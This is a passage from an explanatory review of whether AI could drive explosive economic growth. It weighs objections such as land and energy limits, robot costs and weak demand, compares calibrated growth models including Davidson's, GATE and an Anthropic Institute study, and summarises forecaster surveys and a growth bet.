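People may keep some work because customers want a person to do it. Computers have long played better chess than any human, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments. Moll and Imas call such products "relational goods". They also point to "messy jobs", which are hard to automate completely.

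Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. They calculate that output could still rise more than 3,000-fold if buyers can substitute between goods fairly easily (an elasticity of about 0.7). If a quarter of tasks are reserved for people and the elasticity is one third, output rises only eightfold, and growth averages 30 percent a year only if that rise takes less than about eight years. This lower elasticity is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, so it deserves more weight than Erdil and Besiroglu give it.

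They also assume that the human share stays fixed. People who became much richer might spend more on private teachers, live music and personal care, which would raise that share. But if AI systems owned property and bought things, whether a person had made something might not affect their choices. Lasting demand for human work would rule out permanent growth of 30 percent, though growth could still reach that rate for several years first.

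### Land, energy and physical limits

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI can provide more on-screen entertainment but won't create more land or natural resources. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who makes a similar objection to ordinary growth. At 3.5 percent a year, the economy would be about 30 times its present size in a century, and he says the resources we currently use couldn't support that. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take 13 years.

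Erdil and Besiroglu compare humanity's current use of energy and land with the total available. By their figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,100 times as much energy as humanity consumes, and built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If land and energy use grew in proportion to output, there would be enough land for 16 years of 30 percent growth and enough sunlight for nearly 27.

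These totals are generous because they assume solar panels covering every ocean and forest. Capturing a hundredth of the sunlight would allow only about nine years of such growth, though three years is enough to meet a strict definition of explosive growth. Using energy more efficiently or adding other sources of power would extend the limit. The limits set by basic physics are higher. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that Earth could in principle run the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> human brains, about ten million for every person alive.

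They are less confident about whether land, energy and equipment would be bottlenecks in practice. Growth has become roughly 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one serious new bottleneck has emerged in that time, slow population growth. They applied a simple statistical rule to that record and estimated a 40 percent chance that another would emerge before growth speeds up tenfold. They lowered this to between 10 and 33 percent, partly because building AI workers could cause a burst of growth even if another input later became scarce. Finite resources will eventually end fast growth, but they allow for a decade or so of it.

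### The time needed to build robots and factories

Power stations, mines and factories take time to build even where land and energy are plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu treat China's catch-up boom as the best precedent. Growth there peaked at about 15 percent in a single year, fast enough to double an economy in five years. They find twice that rate, about 30 percent, plausible if AI helps with construction.

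China could buy machines and designs from richer countries, which the world as a whole won't be able to do. AI computing capacity has grown much faster, doubling about every ten months, but chips are a small part of the economy, and their makers can draw workers, materials and power from the rest of it. If every industry tried to expand at that pace, none could take those resources from the others.

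Delays between investment and production matter little in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, but they can matter more near the threshold. Suppose people invest a quarter of output, and machines are productive enough to give 30 percent growth if they start working immediately. If each machine takes a year to come into use, growth falls to about 23 percent. With a two-year delay, growth is just under 20 percent, and the machines would have to be 69 percent more productive to bring it back to 30 percent.

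The price of robots is a more concrete test. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 for an AI worker covers only computing, and they mention that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, people in their model would have to invest 83 percent of output to get 30 percent growth. If half of them did, they would have to invest 56 percent. Some East Asian countries have saved about 40 percent of output, and at that rate the average cost of an AI worker would have to fall to about $40,000 to reach 30 percent growth.

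The current price of robots doesn't rule out explosive growth, because a robot that works day and night might replace several people, and mass production should make robots cheaper. But the price suggests that anyone expecting 30 percent growth soon should be able to point to robots that can do general work and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and to factories that can make hundreds of millions of them.

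### Buyers and investment

According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), almost all studies of AI and growth look at how much more the economy could produce, and few cover what the extra output would be for. Someone has to want the output and be able to pay for it.

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), describes how large-scale automation could weaken its own market by raising the share of output that goes to investment and shrinking the share that consumers buy. According to BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), firms that foresee a smaller market for AI-made goods may then decide that automating the next task would be unprofitable, so productivity stalls even though the technology works.

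There are good replies to this argument. Firms and wealthy owners also buy things, and orders for chips, power stations and robots could keep factories busy for years. Governments could tax the owners of machines and give the money to people who would spend it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked through several models and found that growth would turn negative only under unrealistic assumptions. He still thinks displaced workers' lost spending could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

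Saving can have a large effect on growth that is hard to predict. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's automation model gives growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). Weak demand could also hold growth down for as long as income stayed concentrated among people who didn't spend or invest it productively. Governments can redistribute income, so this is better seen as a removable obstacle than a permanent limit.

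### Cyberattacks

AI that can find flaws in software may help attackers as much as defenders. A single attack, however severe, would lower output once, and growth might then be unusually fast as people repaired the damage. To keep growth below 30 percent in an economy that could otherwise grow by 35 percent, attacks would have to reduce output by a further 3.7 percent every year.

The indirect effects of cyberattacks could last longer. Banks, hospitals and power companies might refuse to connect AI systems to their equipment, so people would still do many tasks. Cyberattacks would then hold growth back mainly by slowing automation. They could prevent explosive growth altogether only if defence stayed so far behind attack that firms never trusted the systems.

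### Whether automated research is necessary

Moll and Imas include explosive technological progress among the requirements for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree because, in their model, a fast-growing supply of cheap AI workers produces 30 percent growth without any technical progress. They think slow research is very unlikely to block explosive growth.

Their reply depends on AI workers being cheap, and for physical jobs that probably requires a lot of research on robots. The two routes to explosive growth are therefore not fully independent. If research stays slow, robots may stay too expensive for the supply of AI workers to grow quickly. Rapid progress in robotics is probably necessary within Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years, but by 2100 even ordinary progress might make robots cheap enough.

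Models of automation can understate how hard it is to make the progress needed for explosive growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough. The article makes clear that this result assumes the tasks only humans can do don't create bottlenecks.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds, and what they said later

Erdil and Besiroglu offered three arguments for explosive growth: AI would restore the feedback between output and ideas, the number of AI workers could grow quickly, and rapid automation could cause a large one-time jump. They consider the third argument the weakest, since the jump could take decades, and in 2023 the world's computers could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

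Against these they set nine objections and estimated the chance that each would block explosive growth. The last column shows what each obstacle would do if it were real:

| Objection | Chance of blocking it | Effect on 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Delay, unless it is lasting and nearly worldwide |
| Scarce land, energy or equipment | 10–33% | Delay while people build; resources eventually end growth |
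| Gradual automation | 10–33% | Delay, or no explosion if the gains stay spread out |
| Unreliable AI | 10–33% | Delay until developers fix it |
| Statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% | None on actual growth |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% | Could rule it out if robots also stay expensive |
| Preference for human work | 1–10% | Rules out lasting explosive growth, but not a burst |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10% | None; a reason for doubt |
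| Laws of physics | 1–10% | A permanent limit, but a distant one |

If each "unlikely" objection has a 20 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, each "very unlikely" one has a 5 percent chance, and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them blocks it is about 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reach roughly even odds because they think the objections tend to be right or wrong together. If large numbers of very capable AI systems are good at solving problems, they will help with energy, robots and reliability. The same reasoning weakens Moll and Imas's list. Five independent conditions with a 70 percent chance each would all hold only 17 percent of the time, but conditions with a common cause would all hold more often.

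The paper's introduction gives even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth, but its conclusion gives even odds of explosive growth assuming AI can do nearly all work. If that kind of AI had a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2100, the conclusion's version would put the overall chance of explosive growth at about 30 percent.

Since then, both researchers have left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Its launch statement, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, describes explosive growth as "likely to result from completely automating labor". That sounds more confident than the paper, and the founders now have a financial interest in the outcome. But they didn't expect it soon, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they discussed why artificial general intelligence might take another three decades.

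In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil had also suggested measuring progress by when growth would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for American growth above 5 percent was between 2055 and 2060. Erdil is one of the best-known defenders of explosive growth, but at the time he expected slower growth over the next 15 years than Moll and Imas's sceptical baseline.

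## Getting growth rates and dates out of calibrated models

Erdil's date was a personal judgement, but a date can also come from a calibrated model. An economist writes equations for automation and growth, chooses a value for each parameter, and computes the economy's output year by year. The date for any threshold is the first year in which growth exceeds it. The result is no more reliable than the chosen values, but a reader can change one assumption and see how far the date moves.

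Four such models appeared between 2023 and 2026. Their growth rates range from about 2 percent a year to well over 100 percent, mostly because of different assumptions about how soon AI takes over people's work.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) estimates how long it might take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He calls the 20 percent threshold fairly arbitrary, and estimates that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

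Davidson considered measuring takeoff by the time GDP growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent. Those figures would be easy to check, but AI's abilities might grow explosively while GDP responded late or hardly at all. In his model, unlimited AI without more buildings or machines would raise GDP only about sixfold. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of a house, which needs physical materials however much thought goes into it. The report still includes growth as a secondary measure, using the time from 5 to 20 percent. Davidson chose 5 percent because it is well above the recent rate, and 20 percent because he expected people to struggle to keep up at that pace.

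The central quantity in the model is effective compute, the computation used to train the largest AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{algorithm quality} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks (his definition of AGI) would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He had little evidence for this number. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor closer to 100. He considered any factor between 10 and 100,000,000 plausible.

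Davidson expected human effort alone to increase effective compute roughly threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A more detailed simulation gave 12 years. AI shortens this time by helping to design chips and algorithms and by enlarging the economy that pays for them. Including these effects reduced the simulated time to five years. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he found plausible. The median time was three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and another tenth over 12 years.

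The same runs give doubling times for gross world product (GWP), which convert into growth rates:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of GWP | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

Growth therefore passes 30 percent about two years before AI could do everything. The median date for AI that could do everything was 2043, which puts the start of explosive growth around 2041. This estimate is rough because the medians for different quantities come from different runs.

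The date depends heavily on a guess about how much computation it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median guess was 10<sup>36</sup> operations. When he lowered it to about 10<sup>31</sup>, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

Davidson warns that the growth rates in the table are too high because the model leaves out any delay between developing AI and using it. In the notation of Kokotajlo's argument, the model sets *d<sub>G</sub>*, the delay before growth speeds up, to zero. The fact that growth explodes before AGI arrives in this model is therefore no evidence that real growth would speed up early enough to serve as a warning.

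### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank human tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any moment machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The path of growth then depends on how many tasks lie far up the scale. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's own summary, names this as the key difference between the four scenarios:

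- **Business as usual.** People automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, forever, and output grows by about 2 percent a year.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything within 20 years.
- **Aggressive AGI.** Machines can do everything within five years.
- **Bout of automation.** Machines quickly take over a large group of tasks, perhaps office work, but a long tail of harder ones remains.

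The 20-year and five-year figures come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Korinek and Suh thus supply the date as an input, and the model produces the growth rate.

Once machines can do everything, growth depends on how much of the output households choose to invest in more machines. It settles at

$$g = \frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2} = 0.18.$$

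Here *A* is again the yearly output of one unit of capital, *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* is how reluctant they are to consume less now to consume more later. The formula gives continuously compounded growth, so 18 percent is equivalent to 19.7 percent from one year to the next, and output doubles in just under four years. This growth rate is about nine times that of the business-as-usual scenario, which is close to Cotra's factor of ten but well short of Davidson's 30 percent.

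Korinek and Suh describe these parameter values as standard, but together the values imply that people invest 56 percent of what they produce. If people invested 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have, the simpler formula *g* = *sA* − *d* would give growth of 10 percent. At 25 percent it would give 2.5 percent, close to today's rate. Growth would pass 30 percent if each unit of capital produced a third more.

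Two extensions of the model give opposite results. In the first, a tenth of income goes to the owners of something nobody can produce, such as minerals. With no other technical progress, the return on new machines falls until people stop adding them, and growth ends. In the second, machines also take over research, and growth can accelerate without limit. The 18 percent figure holds only if nothing is permanently scarce and technology improves only through automation.

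### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, combines a compute-based account of AI like Davidson's with a standard model of saving. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment pays for computation and for research on chips and algorithms, the resulting AI takes over a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The high cost of expanding too quickly slows this loop.

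In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of the world's consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how automation will proceed. The model has no competing companies and no wages or interest rates, so nobody can check it against market prices.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent when AI has automated somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. They had expected explosive growth, but not so long before full automation, because they thought the remaining human tasks would hold the economy back more.

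The default run also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It doesn't match the personal forecast of Erdil, a GATE co-author, either. He didn't expect even 5 percent growth in America until the late 2050s.

The error may come from how GATE models investment. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output and 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. The planned spending is so high because the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, so machines that could do their work would be worth a very large investment. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they also allow that investors may know of problems the model leaves out, such as the cost of automating physical work. Either way, GATE's investment figure is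 too far from actual spending for the model to be a good source of dates.

To make the results less extreme, Epoch added three optional assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors fear that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

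Full automation eventually happens in every run, although investors' fear of a stall affects how much they spend. The runs with these restraints therefore show that explosive growth in GATE can occur even with cautious investors and immobile workers. They don't test what happens if some work is never automated, which is the possibility that Jones and Tonetti worry about.

GATE also leaves out things that would raise growth. In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms, but not research on medicines, batteries or anything else. Including this other research would often make growth accelerate without limit, which the model's solution method can't handle. Potlogea and Ho recommend using GATE for qualitative lessons only. The model is enough to support their conclusion that a forecaster shouldn't put the chance of 30 percent growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

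### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The most detailed of the four models, published in September 2026, covers only the American economy up to the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They work for or with the company but state that the views are their own. This conflict of interest could bias the results in either direction, since large economic effects make the company's product look good, while mass unemployment would invite regulation.

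A scenario has five main inputs: how much of the economy's work AI could affect, how much of that work people do with AI, how much more productive AI makes it, how often AI replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new human tasks appear for each task automated. The first input is a share that weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2024.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
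|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs* | | | |
| Work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
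| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 and 30 percent. The model applies AI only to cognitive jobs (office, professional, managerial and sales), which make up 62 percent of employment. So 30 percent of all work is almost half of today's cognitive work.

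The first step from inputs to growth resembles Acemoglu's calculation. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work, the productivity gain is 0.8 in logarithms, and labour earns 60 percent of income:

$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.8 = 0.144$$

The exact solution is that total factor productivity (TFP) rises 13.4 percent above its path without AI. GDP ends 32 percent higher because firms also install 56 percent more capital. Growth is so high in 2030 because most of these increases come in the last two years. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) has GDP in this scenario rising from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $44.4 trillion in January 2030, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. With AI, growth averages 9.4 percent a year.

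Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects in the extreme scenario as transformative, but growth is only about half of Davidson's 30 percent threshold. They report it as 15.4 percent in logarithms, which is 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. The same scenario easily passes the threshold in the research agenda that Korinek wrote with Brynjolfsson and others, because TFP grows at more than seven times its normal rate of 1 percent. The substantial scenario falls short of that threshold, with TFP growing 2.3 times as fast as normal. But its GDP growth of 5.4 percent is higher than the 4.7 percent the American economy reached in the best year of the dot-com boom.

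The weight the extreme scenario deserves depends mostly on how fast people adopt AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's work and that people did a tenth of that work with it, or 1.4 percent of all work. To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, that share has to grow 21-fold in three and a half years. The 14 percent comes from data on how people use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and is probably low, because it counts help with a task at half weight and ignores rare uses. The one-tenth figure is a judgement that draws on Census Bureau surveys of firms.

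Counting only cognitive jobs raises the 14 percent to 22 percent, slightly above the level from which Davidson measured his median of three years. But Davidson's measure counts work that AI could take over completely, while the newer one counts work for which people already use AI a fair amount. The 22 percent therefore doesn't show that the three years have begun.

GDP barely differs between the scenarios before 2028, so it can't yet show which one is closest to reality. The use of AI would show this sooner. The curves in the paper imply that by mid-2027 people will be doing about 1.9 percent of all work with AI in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one.

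The 15 percent could also be a temporary peak. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots. If one extends their extreme curves past 2030, the share of work done with AI rises by 13 percentage points during 2029, 12 during 2030, 9 during 2031 and 5 during 2032, as AI runs out of cognitive work to take over. Without robots or much faster research, growth would then fall back, and the boom would have greatly raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

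Korinek and colleagues tested two of their less certain assumptions. The first is how readily the economy supplies more capital when the return on it rises. Their standard value is higher than ordinary saving over five years would suggest, because they expect investors around the world to pay for data centres that take only a year or two to build. With a third of that value, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above the path without AI, and with unlimited capital it is 43 percent above. They don't report growth rates for these cases, but if growth changes in proportion to the extra output, it would be roughly 11 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. Even unlimited capital, then, wouldn't bring this scenario to 30 percent growth.

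The second test varies how quickly pay in cognitive jobs falls when demand for the workers drops. This hardly affects output, which ends between 29 and 37 percent higher than it would without AI, but it changes how workers bear the loss. If pay adjusts at once, it ends 42 percent lower than it would without AI, and cognitive unemployment is only 2.6 percent. If pay adjusts very slowly, it ends slightly higher than it would without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

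Neither test covers the model's weakest part, its treatment of research. In the model, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy and, with it, the research budget. In the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030. Self-improving AI enters only through the productivity gains the user chooses. Korinek and colleagues call the research effect a likely lower bound and say that the model can't produce the explosive growth found by Davidson and colleagues in 2026. The model's failure to reach 30 percent is therefore no evidence against an explosion that starts in AI research. But the model also leaves out weak consumer demand and financial crises, which could slow growth.

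Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they did survey 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how much time it will save. They then ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. Nobody in the survey named a growth rate, so these figures aren't the public's forecasts of growth. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

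### Why the models disagree

The table compares the models and converts each one's measure of bottlenecks into an elasticity of substitution between tasks (lower means tighter bottlenecks).

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | Headline growth | When growth passes 30% | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | 0.67 | 33% two years before full automation | Around 2041, on a rough reading | Computation needed to train AGI |
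| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | 0.5 | 18% in the long run | Not at the long-run rate | People invest 56% of output |
| GATE, default | 0.61 | 23% in 2027 | With 50–70% of tasks automated | A planner invests 24% of world output in AI |
| GATE, with restraints | 0.61 | 12% with 40% of tasks automated | Around full automation | Full automation eventually happens |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | 15.4% in 2030 | Not by 2030 | AI's share of work grows 21-fold |

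Bottlenecks explain little of the disagreement because the models use similar elasticities. All are well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, so the models may share a bias towards fast growth.

The models also differ less in how fast the economy grows at a given level of automation than in when AI reaches that level. When AI does about 30 percent of the work, growth is more than 20 percent in GATE's default version and 15 percent in the Anthropic Institute's model. GATE with its restraints gives 12 percent at a somewhat higher level of automation. AI doesn't do 30 percent of the work until 2030 in the Institute's extreme scenario, and much later in the other two, while growth in GATE's default version is already above 20 percent in 2027.

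Beyond that point, the models treat physical work differently. GATE treats plumbing and accounting as the same kind of task, so enough computation eventually automates both. In the Institute's model, AI cannot do the work that makes up 38 percent of employment, and growth has to slow once AI has taken over the rest. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios assume that everything is automated, and their growth rate then depends on how much people are willing to invest.

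None of the four models' dates comes from economics. Davidson's date follows from a guess about training computation, and Korinek and Suh's from Hinton's range. GATE's depends on a planner who invests far more than anyone does in reality, and the Anthropic Institute chose 2030 before running its model. Economists can still use these models to work out how fast an economy would grow if AI took over a given share of work by a given year.

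## Making forecasts and bets, and deciding whether the threshold has been crossed

To put a probability on 30 percent growth, a forecaster has to judge how fast AI will improve and how the economy will respond. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people for both judgements between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public.

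### The 2026 survey

Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave slow progress 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

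Respondents also forecast American GDP growth, averaged over five years. The table gives each group's median, first for their overall view and then on the assumption that AI progress is rapid:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
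| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is barely above the 2.4 percent average for 2021 to 2025. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they expect growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. The American economy grew faster than that between 1951 and 1973, averaging about 4 percent a year.

Less likely outcomes matter more for a 30 percent threshold. The median economist saw a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would average more than 7 percent if progress was rapid. Pooling the economists' full distributions, which preserves the views of outliers, raises the 7 percent figure to 8.4 percent. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so their forecasts imply roughly a 1.4 percent chance of rapid progress followed by growth above 8.4 percent. AI experts' pooled forecasts gave at least a one in ten chance of growth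 above 10 percent if progress was rapid.

The survey gives no probability for 30 percent growth, because Karger and colleagues cut off the pooled distributions at 10 percent. Five-year averages also hide short bursts. Four years of 3 percent growth and one of 30 percent average only 7.9 percent.

To explain their forecasts, economists mainly cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The same argument would have misled Davidson's imaginary forecaster in 1750.

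There are reasons to give the survey less weight. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues think respondents may have stuck too closely to them. Davidson made the same complaint about the 2018 survey of economists. The answers also predate AI's mathematical breakthroughs in the autumn of 2026.

Other forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that experts have been underestimating the pace of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed the institute's regular panel in April and May 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80 percent of the time would take a person 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

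However, faster AI progress might not change the growth forecasts much. In February 2026, the institute's panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same. In a later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's forecasts pointed to rapid progress doubling GDP growth in advanced economies, to about 4 percent.

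The same panel takes transformative AI (TAI) more seriously than these growth rates suggest. In the spring round, members used a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, which places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Someone who defines TAI by Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural revolution could therefore cite this panel for odds of about one in three, but the institute's surveys offer almost no support for expecting TAI defined by 30 percent growth.

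### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. The economist Tom Cunningham collected forecasts for 2025 to 2035 and concluded, in words that Karger and colleagues quote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, a sceptic and an enthusiast would expect similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do.

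Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They split the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84 percent comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, 16.1 percent from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI progress would produce, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

The 0.3 percent is probably too low because the calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one category, and so counts disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about the economy. Correcting this would probably move only a percent or two of the variance, because the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are 0.6 percentage points apart. Economists may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. Karger and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the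 16.1 percent, but their reading of the written answers suggests it isn't a large part.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation compares economists with one another, while Cunningham's collection includes people at AI companies. Half of the economists put the probability of rapid progress between about 7 and 20 percent, so they disagreed little about it, whereas someone who considered it almost certain would differ from all of them.

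Even so, differences in expected AI progress can't explain the whole gap. In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at about 60 percent if AI could do any remote job. The economists were asked to imagine AI that also surpasses people at most physical tasks, and their median forecast was 3.5 percent. Because the economists were considering AI at least as capable, a disagreement that large must be mostly about how the economy would respond.

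### Forecasts from people close to AI

Moll and Imas cite Cunningham's collection as evidence that forecasts of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders. Besides Amodei's 10 to 15 percent and Aschenbrenner's "30%/year and beyond", they quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who recommends "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s".

Moll and Imas read this as a forecast of 100 percent growth a year, but the passage they quote doesn't include how long each doubling takes. Two doublings in ten years would require growth of 15 percent a year, and three would require 23 percent. Elon Musk endorsed the post, but The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could raise American growth in 2027 to only about 4 percent, from 2 percent without it. In September, the median forecast at the Federal Reserve was 2.4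 percent.

Some insiders estimate the level of future output. Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). This figure is close to the result of the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, so it probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

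People at AI companies see new systems before anyone else, but they benefit when investors expect a boom. Moll and Imas suspect that these people generalise from the change around them to the rest of the economy, where most work is very different from software research. Economists may generalise too readily from a past in which no machine could do most human work.

### Forecasting the level first

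Moll and Imas advise forecasting the level first, which helps in checking such forecasts. Their figure of 4.7 percent a year for doubling in 15 years assumes that growth speeds up immediately. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first seven years, it must average 7.2 percent over the remaining eight. A forecaster who expects AI to spread slowly at first should therefore expect a higher peak than the 4.7 percent average suggests.

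To predict whether growth will reach 30 percent a year, a forecaster needs a view about when growth will come as well as how large output will be. Suppose a forecaster expects output to be 3.6 times as large in 15 years. Output could reach that level through steady growth of 8.8 percent a year, which would never meet Davidson's definition, or through 11 years of 2 percent growth followed by four years of 30 percent, which would meet it easily.

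### Bets on 15 and 30 percent

In August 2026 Moll and four others agreed on the terms of a *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000.

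At these odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, so MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher than that and Moll's side should think it is lower.

The odds are also an imperfect guide to what the bettors believe. Payments are adjusted for inflation, but an extra $100,000 is still worth less to someone an economic boom has made rich. The terms have no provision for catastrophes, so a person who expected AI to bring both fast growth and disaster would have little reason to bet on growth. The bettors have put no money in escrow and rely on one another's reputations for payment.

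The terms deal with several problems that a vaguer bet would leave open:

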